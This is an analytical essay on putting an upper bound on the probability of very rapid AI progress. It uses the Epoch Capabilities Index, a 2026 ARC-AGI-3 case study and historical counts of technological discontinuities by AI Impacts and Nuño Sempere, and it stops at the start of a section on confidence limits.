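# Bounding the probability of very rapid AI progress from historical precedent, statistics and expert estimates

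## Stating the event: what counts as very rapid AI progress

On the broadest measures, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved fairly smoothly from year to year. Very rapid progress is a departure from that trend, either a sudden jump, when one new system does what people expected to see only years later, or a sharp acceleration, when the yearly rate of improvement rises sharply and stays up. Researchers mostly discuss both as "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and they disagree widely about how long it will last.

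Much of the disagreement concerns what will probably happen, but people who have to prepare often need an upper limit on the chance of very rapid progress. Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save it $50 billion if AI progress suddenly sped up. The spending pays for itself if the chance is above 2%. A best estimate of 1% isn't enough to rule out the spending if the evidence behind it is so thin that it fits a chance of 10% nearly as well. To drop the preparations safely, the ministry needs grounds for thinking that the chance is below 2%.

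Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that planners spend less effort on exact probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, and the RAND team wants governments to treat AI scenarios the same way. This is sensible advice about whether to have a plan, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend or which unlikely contingencies to leave out. For those decisions, even a loose bound on the probability is useful.

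Possibility claims, estimates and upper bounds are easy to confuse. "AI progress could suddenly speed up" is a possibility claim, and it is true whether the chance is one in a million or 40%. "About 5%" is an estimate, the author's best single figure. "No more than 20%, with 95% confidence, provided that past technologies are a fair guide" is an upper bound. The confidence level describes the method, which should give a limit at or above the true chance in at least 95 of every 100 uses. An author can state this bound without believing that the chance is 20%. The limit may be high because the danger is real, or only because the records are short. The proviso is part of the bound, so a reader who rejects it has no reason to accept the 20%.

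Most bounds start with a count of past events. Suppose a historian follows 50 technologies for 40 years each and finds two sudden jumps. The 50 technologies are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the frequency. The exposure is the number of chances the event had to occur, measured here as either 50 technologies or 2,000 technology-years. Dividing the jumps by the exposure gives the base rate, which is 4% per technology or one jump per 1,000 technology-years. Both rates come from the same data, so a bound that uses either one has to keep its unit.

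The base rate carries over to AI only within one regime, a period in which the same process generates the data. A century of river levels is a poor guide to next year's flood if somebody has just built a dam upstream, and AI systems that do AI research might be a similar change. The planner wants to bound a tail probability, which here is the probability that the amount of AI progress in a set period exceeds some high threshold.

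### Two yardsticks for AI progress

Raw test scores are a poor measure of AI progress, because tests differ in difficulty and good models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, therefore combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model is assigned an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, with the values fitted to reproduce the observed scores as closely as possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting rapid accelerations as one use of the index.

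Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a ten-point gain as, in theory, equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The time horizon is easier to picture. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of this horizon. If that still holds, a steady gain of 14 ECI points a year means the time horizon doubles 2.8 times, or grows about sevenfold, every year. Plotted in hours, this steady progress appears as an ever-steeper curve, so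 Epoch's analysts take the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting a trend.

### Four ways to define the event

The first definition applies to technology in general and comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). A discontinuity is an advance that pushes a progress metric substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. For example, the ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts has looked for such jumps in many technologies and regards those above about ten years as rare.

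A jump in this sense differs from an acceleration. Suppose the ECI has been rising by 14 points a year. If one model adds an extra 28 points and progress then resumes at 14 points a year, that is a two-year jump, and five years later the index is still 28 points above the old trend. If instead the pace doubles to 28 points a year, the index is 28 points above the old trend after two years and 70 points above it after five. Someone who checks only at the two-year mark cannot tell these cases apart. A jump and an acceleration can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

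Other writers define rapid progress by how long it takes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long AI would take to get from human-level to far superhuman ability. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The meanings of these labels have since shifted. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement "over months or years", which is Bostrom's moderate case. In a report that Open Philanthropy published, Tom Davidson defined the period more precisely, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

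Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as expecting "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling starts before any four-year doubling has finished, and slow otherwise. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

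The remaining definition is a ratio, the number of years of progress made in one year. It covers both jumps and accelerations, since the gain may come from one model or from twenty, but its meaning depends on which pace is used as the baseline. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and puts the pace for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. With the faster pace as the baseline, five years of progress in one would be a gain of 70 points within twelve months. With the slower one, recent progress already amounts to more than two years in one.

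### Where the definitions come apart

Progress can be very rapid without any sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only a little higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Davidson expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. A feedback loop, in which AI improves the research that improves AI, could also produce rapid progress without a jump. AI Impacts acknowledges that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but says the effect might be much the same for people living through it. Finding few jumps in the past is therefore not evidence against a fast feedback loop without some further argument.

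The economic test can also fail in the other direction, by indicating a fast takeoff when AI itself has improved quite evenly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point with an economy in two parts, one that AI drives and one that it doesn't. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the AI part is 2% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. If total output is 100 today, it is 121 after one year (20 from AI and 101 from the rest) and 304 after two (200 and 104). So output more than doubles in the second year. In the four years before that, it rose from about 90 to 121, or by 35%. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate throughout. Total growth sped up because that sector became a larger share of the economy.

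Conversely, a model could jump ten years ahead on every scientific benchmark and barely change world output, because of regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of chips to run it on.

The probability of a very rapid takeoff depends on which tasks are counted, even within one author's forecast. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy to 100% in less than a year, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. If he counts only tasks in AI research and development, the chance falls to 10%. Both figures reflect the same view of how AI will develop. He expects AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time it can do 20% of all tasks, the automation of AI research is further along and progress is faster. Quoting his probability of a takeoff under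 a year without saying which tasks it covers could therefore introduce an error of a factor of two and a half.

The RAND team finds that people who share definitions and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. But they matter for setting an upper limit, because a limit on one event also holds for a second only if the second cannot happen without the first. Every ten-year jump in the ECI is also at least a five-year jump, so a 3% limit on five-year jumps also holds for ten-year jumps (though not the reverse). World output can double in a year without any jump in the ECI, as the two-part economy illustrates, so the 3% limit does not apply to Christiano's fast takeoff.

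### Five choices that fix an event

A probability can be checked once its author has specified the metric, the threshold, the time window, the trend for comparison, and what the probability is conditional on. The table gives these for two example events.

| Choice | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Best ECI score of any model | World economic output |
| Threshold | A gain of 42 points | A doubling |
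| Time window | Any 12 months up to the end of 2030 | Any 12 months up to the end of 2040 |
| Trend for comparison | 14 points a year, the pace since September 2024 | No complete four-year doubling beforehand |
| Condition | None; any year counts | AI systems already do all AI research |

Event A is a gain of 42 points in one year, which is three years of progress at the newer pace of 14 points a year, or seven years at the older pace of 6. Raising the threshold can only lower the probability, and lengthening the window can only raise it, so the same beliefs can easily produce a reassuring or an alarming figure. For example, "less than 2%" for a single year and "less than 10%" for five years may express the same beliefs.

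Authors leave the condition unstated more often than any other choice in defining the event. Suppose that the yearly chance of Event A is 1% while people do most AI research and 20% once AI systems do all of it. A record that covers only years of human research can at best put a limit on the 1%. A planner who applies that limit to the years after automation could greatly underestimate the chance of Event A.

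It is also unclear when those years begin. The RAND team suggests that planners revise their longer-timeline assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, while Davidson measures from 20% automation to 100%. OpenAI has determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to safety documentation quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi. It is the first model with that rating that the company has deployed externally. The model is still some way from doing all AI research, but there is no longer a clear boundary between "before automation" and "after automation".

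### One half-year, two verdicts

In a real case from the spring and summer of 2026, the answer depends on the metric. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation included only games that at least two of ten ordinary people had solved on first contact. The best AI model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

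By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This score is the closest to a like-for-like comparison with the March results. It comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The March runs used a similar setup, with a fixed prompt and the model's whole reply carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

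Astra's score on the ECI was close to the existing trend. The best score in early March was 158.6, from GPT-5.4 Pro. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166, a gain of about seven and a half points in half a year, or 15 a year, compared with a usual pace of 14. Epoch's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, gave 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, with a 90% prediction band from 162.0 to 170.8. In AI Impacts' unit, Astra was less than a month ahead of the trend.

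One model can be both a step change and an ordinary step, partly because of how designers choose benchmark tasks. They pick tasks that people can do and current models can't, because a test that models already pass would be of no use to them. The first score is therefore close to zero by design, so later scores have much more room to rise than to fall.

The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 makes scores rise more steeply as models improve. It divides the human baseline number of moves on a level by the player's own number and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many moves as people gets a quarter of the credit and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game of five levels, a model that plays the first level as efficiently as people and fails the rest scores 6.7%. Matching people on the first two levels brings 20%, three 40%, four 66.7% and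 all five 100%. ARC Prize has also noticed that frontier models behave in an almost binary way on these games, mostly playing within the human range once they have grasped the mechanics.

A more general reason applies to nearly every test scored between 0% and 100%. In the item response model that Epoch's analysts use for their mathematics index, the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The curve is nearly flat when θ is well below b and steep when θ is near b, so a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden jump in the score. As an illustration, we can treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as if it were such a probability, and set b at 165 and a at 0.53 per ECI point so that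 the curve passes through Opus 4.6 (ECI 155, score 0.5%) and Astra (ECI 166, score 63%). As ability then rises in equal steps of three points, from 155 to 158, 161, 164 and 167, the score goes from 0.5% to 2%, 11%, 37% and 74%.

The exercise shows that an ordinary gain would have been enough, but not that Astra's gain was ordinary, because a curve of this shape can fit any two rising points. AI Impacts excludes metrics that go from zero to something from its survey, because with no past progress to divide by, the jump would equal infinitely many years of progress. ARC-AGI-3 was not quite at zero in March, but it had no history, so a figure in years of past progress would be meaningless.

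Part of a jump can also come from the test set-up, or harness. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own context-management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Even when its reasoning effort was set to none, it scored 96.7% with these features, 34 points more than at full effort without them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test under the Standard harness. A limit on jumps in this benchmark would have to name the harness along with the metric.

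The ECI is not clearly a better measure than ARC-AGI-3, because averaging over many benchmarks dampens a leap in any one skill, and that skill may be the one that matters. Lee's breakdown suggests how much the average can hide. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but its 164 on the software engineering version was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Someone worried about AI that automates software work would therefore have recorded no new high that month. For someone worried about agents that cope with unfamiliar situations, learning the rules of a strange game in fewer moves than people need is more relevant than the ECI's trend line.

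## Counting sudden jumps in past technologies

The likelihood of a sudden jump in AI progress depends partly on how often technologies make such jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially extended in 2020) examined past trends ranging from the height of the tallest buildings to the ratings of chess programs. It found ten events that each put some metric clearly more than a century ahead of its previous trend. Such jumps occurred in 32% of the trends, but the researchers had deliberately looked for jumps, so this percentage is not a reliable estimate for ordinary technologies.

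### How AI Impacts chose and measured its trends

The team started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from people who responded to questions on Facebook and Quora or to a bounty on the group's website, and the team found some by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. Discover magazine reported that the bounty paid between $50 and $500 for an example.

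The researchers then needed a metric with historical data. In their own hypothetical example, if someone told them that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, they would look for data on the strength of hooks, but also on their cost or on how many fish one hook could catch. Much of the selection depended on what data they could find, and they left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) mentions 37 trends at the start of its summary and 38 at the end, and the published percentages use 38.

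The researchers measure a jump by converting it into years of progress at the past rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new device raises it to 800 today, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Five years passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers call jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large.

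The result depends on how the old trend is defined. The researchers assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly followed something else, and leaned towards the exponential in unclear cases. Choosing an exponential makes jumps in a rising metric smaller, because an exponential reaches any higher value sooner than a straight line through the same two points. After one surprisingly fast advance, the researchers kept the old trend, but after two in a row they started a new and faster one. A burst of rapid progress therefore counts as one or two jumps, however long it lasts.

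Grace also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier data. She did not count two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, as robust. Each appears as a jump of over a thousand years, but this may only reflect missing records of earlier gins.

### What the count found

AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, 39 of them large. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can cause jumps in several metrics. The table lists the ten events that produced large and robust jumps.

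| Event | Metric | Jump, in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
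| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

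Five more events were robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the iron-hulled warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957), and the Burj Khalifa (2009). The other 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, and often by a hundred, but the trend was too unclear for the departure to be remarkable. An earlier count had 68 jumps instead of 88, but the list of robust events is probably more stable. Grace would be surprised if further checking added or removed more than three.

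Of the 38 trends, 20 (53%) had some jump and 12 (32%) had a large, robust one. The rate per year is harder to estimate. Averaging the rates for each trend gives about 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps. AI Impacts also gives a rate of around 0.02% across all years of all metrics, but this depends heavily on how many early millennia with poor data one includes. The two methods can give very different results. For example, if one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 4,900, the average of their rates is 0.5% a year, but pooling the years gives one jump in 5,000 years, or 0.02% a year.

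Jumps per year may also be the wrong measure. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, and these accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. A field that sets new records every month produces far more data points per year than cathedral building did. If the chance of a jump depends on the amount of progress rather than the time elapsed, a yearly rate from slow trends will be too low for AI.

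### Nuclear weapons, superconductors and the telegraph

Nuclear weapons made the largest of these jumps. Chemists measure an explosive by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its own weight. Over about a thousand years this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 the Fat Man bomb raised it to about 4,500. With these rounded numbers, the old trend doubled every 500 years, so going from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 11 doublings, or 5,600 years. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and the other trends tried there all give more than 3,000. A straight line through the rounded numbers would give about three million years, so the exponential trend is a far more cautious way to measure this jump. The figure kept rising after 1945 and reached 5 million by 1960, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear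 Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015).

However, explosive power per dollar may not have jumped. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, and that the average bomb cost $111,000 per ton including the development programme. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost.

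Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, work only below a certain temperature. Until 1986 the highest known such temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists believed the limit was about 30 kelvin. A ceramic found in 1986 worked at 35 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* records that another, YBa2Cu3O7, worked at 93 kelvin the next year. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took one, so it counts as a 140-year jump. Progress then continued at 5.7 kelvin a year, a rate at which the same gain would have taken only ten years. Because AI's recent trend is fast, a jump of a given physical size would likewise equal fewer years of progress than it would against a slower trend.

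The telegraph jumps depend on a narrow metric, the time AI Impacts calculated for sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic. Until 1858 messages crossed by ship, which took over a week. The first cable carried a 98-word message in about 16 hours but failed within weeks, and the second, in 1866, worked properly. Grace notes that a ship would still have been faster than the first cable for a message of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* explains that the researchers had expected a metric confined to one ocean to jump more easily, because it excludes technologies that work only on land or over short distances. They found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 on a broader measure, the bandwidth of all telecommunications multiplied by the distance covered.

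### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The SS Great Eastern, a passenger steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* first treats the growth of these warships as exponential. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of that trend in tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in weight.

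The warship data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever faster and becomes infinite at a fixed date. The formula is

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3),

with constants c and d chosen to match the data. It follows that 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line, and it reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula predicts infinitely large ships. In 1858 there were eleven years to go. Suppose a ship is five times as large as the curve predicts for that year. Its 1/tonnage³ is 125 times smaller, so the curve reaches that size when 11/125 of a year is left, about a month before the end. The ship is therefore eleven years early, and no ship launched in 1858, however enormous, could have been earlier than that. For weight the figure is 13 years.

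The Navy's own ships showed no jumps either when measured against a hyperbolic trend. Measured against an exponential trend, they showed eleven jumps in tonnage and six in weight, together about a fifth of the survey's 88 jumps.

The hyperbola fits the growth of warships well up to the 1850s, but it cannot have held for much longer. No ship longer than the Great Eastern appeared until 1899. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, looks at length rather than tonnage and finds that other ships took 41 years to catch up. The calculated jumps for this one ship are therefore about 400 years and 11 to 13 years, while its actual lead in length lasted 41 years.

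A lower count of jumps is not necessarily more reassuring. A planner who fits a hyperbola to AI progress will find few jumps, but only because the curve already predicts unlimited progress by a certain date.

### Two trends from AI

AI Impacts examined two AI-related trends and found no jump of more than ten years in either. In the ImageNet competition, where programs label images, every team got at least 25% of the labels wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. That put it a few years ahead of the earlier trend, but two competitions are too few to establish a trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers a much longer period, 1984 to 2018, and its largest jump is four years, in 2008. The chess jump of slightly over five years in 2007, mentioned earlier, comes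 from another of the group's pages. Both series end before today's general-purpose models.

### Describing a trend and predicting from it

The size of a jump also depends on whether we compare it with the trend as it looks now or as it looked at the time. Rick Korzekwa's *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020) distinguishes two methods. We can describe how a metric developed, using everything known today, or we can ask how wrong a forecaster would have been if they had extrapolated the trend just before the jump, using only what people knew then.

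The two usually give the same answer, but transatlantic travel is an exception. When the first aircraft crossed the ocean, nobody could tell whether steamship speeds had been growing linearly or exponentially. Later crossings showed that the growth was linear, which meant steamships would have needed 500 years to match the aircraft. A forecaster who had assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by far less.

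Information can also be scattered or secret. Builders in different parts of the world set records for towers and bridges, and probably nobody at the time had the complete list that researchers have now. The second telegraph cable raises a different problem, because it is nearly as large an advance on the graph as the first but performed about as well as a good telegraph cable normally did. A forecaster in 1860 would have done better to ask when somebody would pay for a working cable than to extrapolate from the first one.

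AI Impacts mostly described past trends as they look in hindsight, partly to avoid guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. But a planner who wants to bound the chance that AI will progress faster than current forecasts predict needs to know about forecasting errors. Hindsight can bias the count in either direction. It made the jump from the first transatlantic flight look larger, but a trend reconstructed from many countries' data may look much smoother than it did to people at the time.

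### Sempere's 50 technologies

Nobody picked the AI Impacts trends at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps. Sempere tried to get a better estimate from 50 technologies on Wikipedia's list on the history of technology. Its editors probably weren't thinking about jumps, although a technology that jumped may well have been more likely to make the list. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and used his own judgement instead of calculating how many years of past progress a jump represented. This let him include technologies for which no good data exist, but he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

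Of the 50 technologies, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24% of the sample. To compare this with AI Impacts' work, he assumed that a closer look would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounds to about 10%. His range of 8% to 24% therefore depends on one person's judgment of the cases and his guess about how many of the big discontinuities would be confirmed.

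To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology took to make its first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The waiting times range from 13 to 163 years and average 88, which gives a rate of roughly 1% a year. Counting from the first mention of each technology instead gives an average of 1,055 years and a rate of 0.1%. He prefers the shorter period because all his big jumps except printing came after about 1850. The 1% rate applies only to technologies that jump at some point. For a technology picked at random, he multiplies it by his 10% estimate of the chance that a technology ever jumps and gets 0.1% a year, about the same as AI Impacts' average.

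For AI, he raised the figures to a 30% chance that it would ever have a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance per year, though he admitted that he had no principled way of doing so. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump. Several commenters disagreed because GPT-3 had continued a trend that researchers had already measured in smaller models. He also thought his rates might apply only while humans do the research.

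In the comments, a member of the AI Impacts team thought 4 in 50 might be too high, but also gave evidence for a higher figure. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies, seven of which Sempere had rated as plausibly big jumps. It had found three jumps, all large and robust. Three in seven is 43% (the comment has 42%), more than the third Sempere had assumed. Applying that rate to his 12 big jumps would confirm about five, or 10% of the sample.

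The argument for a figure lower than 42% was that some entries on the list, which range from robotics to condoms, are broad. A field as broad as robotics contains many technologies, and one of them may well have jumped even if jumps are rare in each. The rate for a single technology should then be much lower than the rate for an entry on the list. But the commenter thought it plausible that AI is also a broad field, in which case 42% would be about right.

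Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to settle much. If the true rate were 32%, there would be a 27% chance of finding exactly three jumps in eight cases and a 28% chance of finding exactly two. He also checked whether breadth mattered in his own data. Big jumps made up 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries, while medium jumps made up 29% of the broad entries and 10% of the narrow ones.

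Other readers objected to what he had counted. One thought that anything looks continuous if you search enough archives, and that asking whether a development surprised other groups would be more useful, as large Western ships might have done in Tokugawa Japan. By that standard, the number of jumps would be higher. Sempere answered that he had not gone looking for continuity. For instance, he had counted radar as a jump, although engineers improved it in several steps during the Second World War. Another reader thought some of the cases were jumps in adoption rather than capability. Petroleum use can rise sharply without a similar improvement in people's ability to heat a house or travel a long way. Leaving out such cases would lower the rate of jumps.

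### When the frequency works as an upper bound

AI Impacts says that the frequency of jumps it found "may be used as a loose upper bound" for similar technological trends, because trends chosen for a suspected jump should contain more jumps than trends in general. But the researchers can also miss jumps, which lowers the measured frequency.

The reported share of trends with a large jump is f = s × m × p, where p is the share among ordinary trends, s is how many times as common such trends are in the selected sample, and m is the share of them that the researchers detect. The reported share is an upper bound on the true share p only if s × m is at least 1. Suppose that selecting trends suspected of jumps makes jumps three times as common (s = 3) and that the researchers detect half of them (m = 0.5). A reported 32% then corresponds to a true share of 21%, so the bound holds. If selection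 makes jumps only 1.5 times as common, the true share is 43%, which exceeds the reported share.

Nobody has measured s or m, but there are reasons to doubt that s is very large. Grace writes that the team found many jumps where it wasn't particularly looking for them, and that its efforts to seek them out "just weren't very effective". If the suggestions did little to help find jumps, the sample was closer to random, and 32% is closer to an estimate than to an upper bound.

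There are also reasons to think that m is below 1. The team examined some trends for only part of their history and dropped others for lack of data. The robustness test removes noise but may also remove real jumps. Sempere gives the example of book prices, which fell sharply after the printing press arrived in Europe. AI Impacts did not count the fall as robust because earlier prices had also fluctuated. Even a perfect selection would leave sampling error, so the 32% also needs a confidence limit.

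The bound can also fail for AI as a whole, because AI Impacts counted jumps per metric and AI has many metrics that matter. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of 20 abilities has a 5% chance of a large jump and that the abilities are independent. The chance of at least one jump is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In practice the abilities of AI models tend to rise together, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. One of Sempere's commenters made this point about GPT-3. A model can be on trend in how well it predicts text and still jump ahead in reasoning or writing code, and a jump in any strategically important ability would count.

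### What the jumps had in common

Grace found that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a planner who sees a jump in AI progress should expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old rate as in the simplest model of a jump.

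Jumps were also far more common in metrics that track features of products, such as the size of ships. A feature is something good to have that isn't the product's main purpose. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and so find many small ones. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation, since they brought a huge jump in explosive power per weight but no visible jump in power per dollar. AI developers compete hard on the abilities of their models, so by the same reasoning those abilities should improve fairly smoothly. However, part of the pattern might be due to features being easier to measure than overall value.

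Some jumps occurred because a technology had to cross a threshold before it could compete. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft could not make the crossing until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of steady improvement appeared in the speed record all at once. Ballistic missiles were an even clearer case. A missile that coasts most of the way must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than any aircraft. Grace thinks that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have seen this jump coming.

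Sudden increases in investment played a part too. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. It's less clear that the money explains the size of the jump, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so even a cheap bomb would have been far above the trend. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that governments may have spent so much partly because they expected such a large gain. The Great Eastern and the Paris Gun had less to do with new science. In both cases somebody paid to push one feature to an extreme that others had not thought worth the cost. Brunel's ship ran at a loss for years, and the German army seems to have built the gun more to frighten Parisians than to destroy the city.

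Whether more money could produce a jump in AI depends on how fast spending is already growing. When the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, a commenter on Sempere's analysis estimated the effect of a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Running for five years, it would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects. But the computing power that developers used for the largest models was growing so quickly that a 10,000-fold increase equaled slightly under four years of progress, too little to count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition. The largest projects now cost far more than $100 million, so $1 trillion would be a smaller multiple today.

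## Turning a count into an upper limit

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of its 38 trends, and Sempere assumed that a closer look would confirm them in 4 of his 50 technologies. Even if every judgement behind these counts is correct, another set of technologies would probably have given different counts. Statisticians allow for this with an upper confidence limit. At the 95% level, the limit is the highest true chance of such a jump that would still produce a count as low as the observed one at least one time in twenty.

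### When the event has never happened

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has gone 14 years, from 2012 to 2026, without a jump of some chosen size. If the chance of a jump is p in every year and the years are independent, the chance of 14 quiet years is (1 − p)^14. With p at 10%, this is 23%, so the quiet record would be unremarkable. With p at 30%, it is 0.7%. The limit is the value of p that makes it exactly 5%:

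(1 − p)^14 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) = 19.3%.

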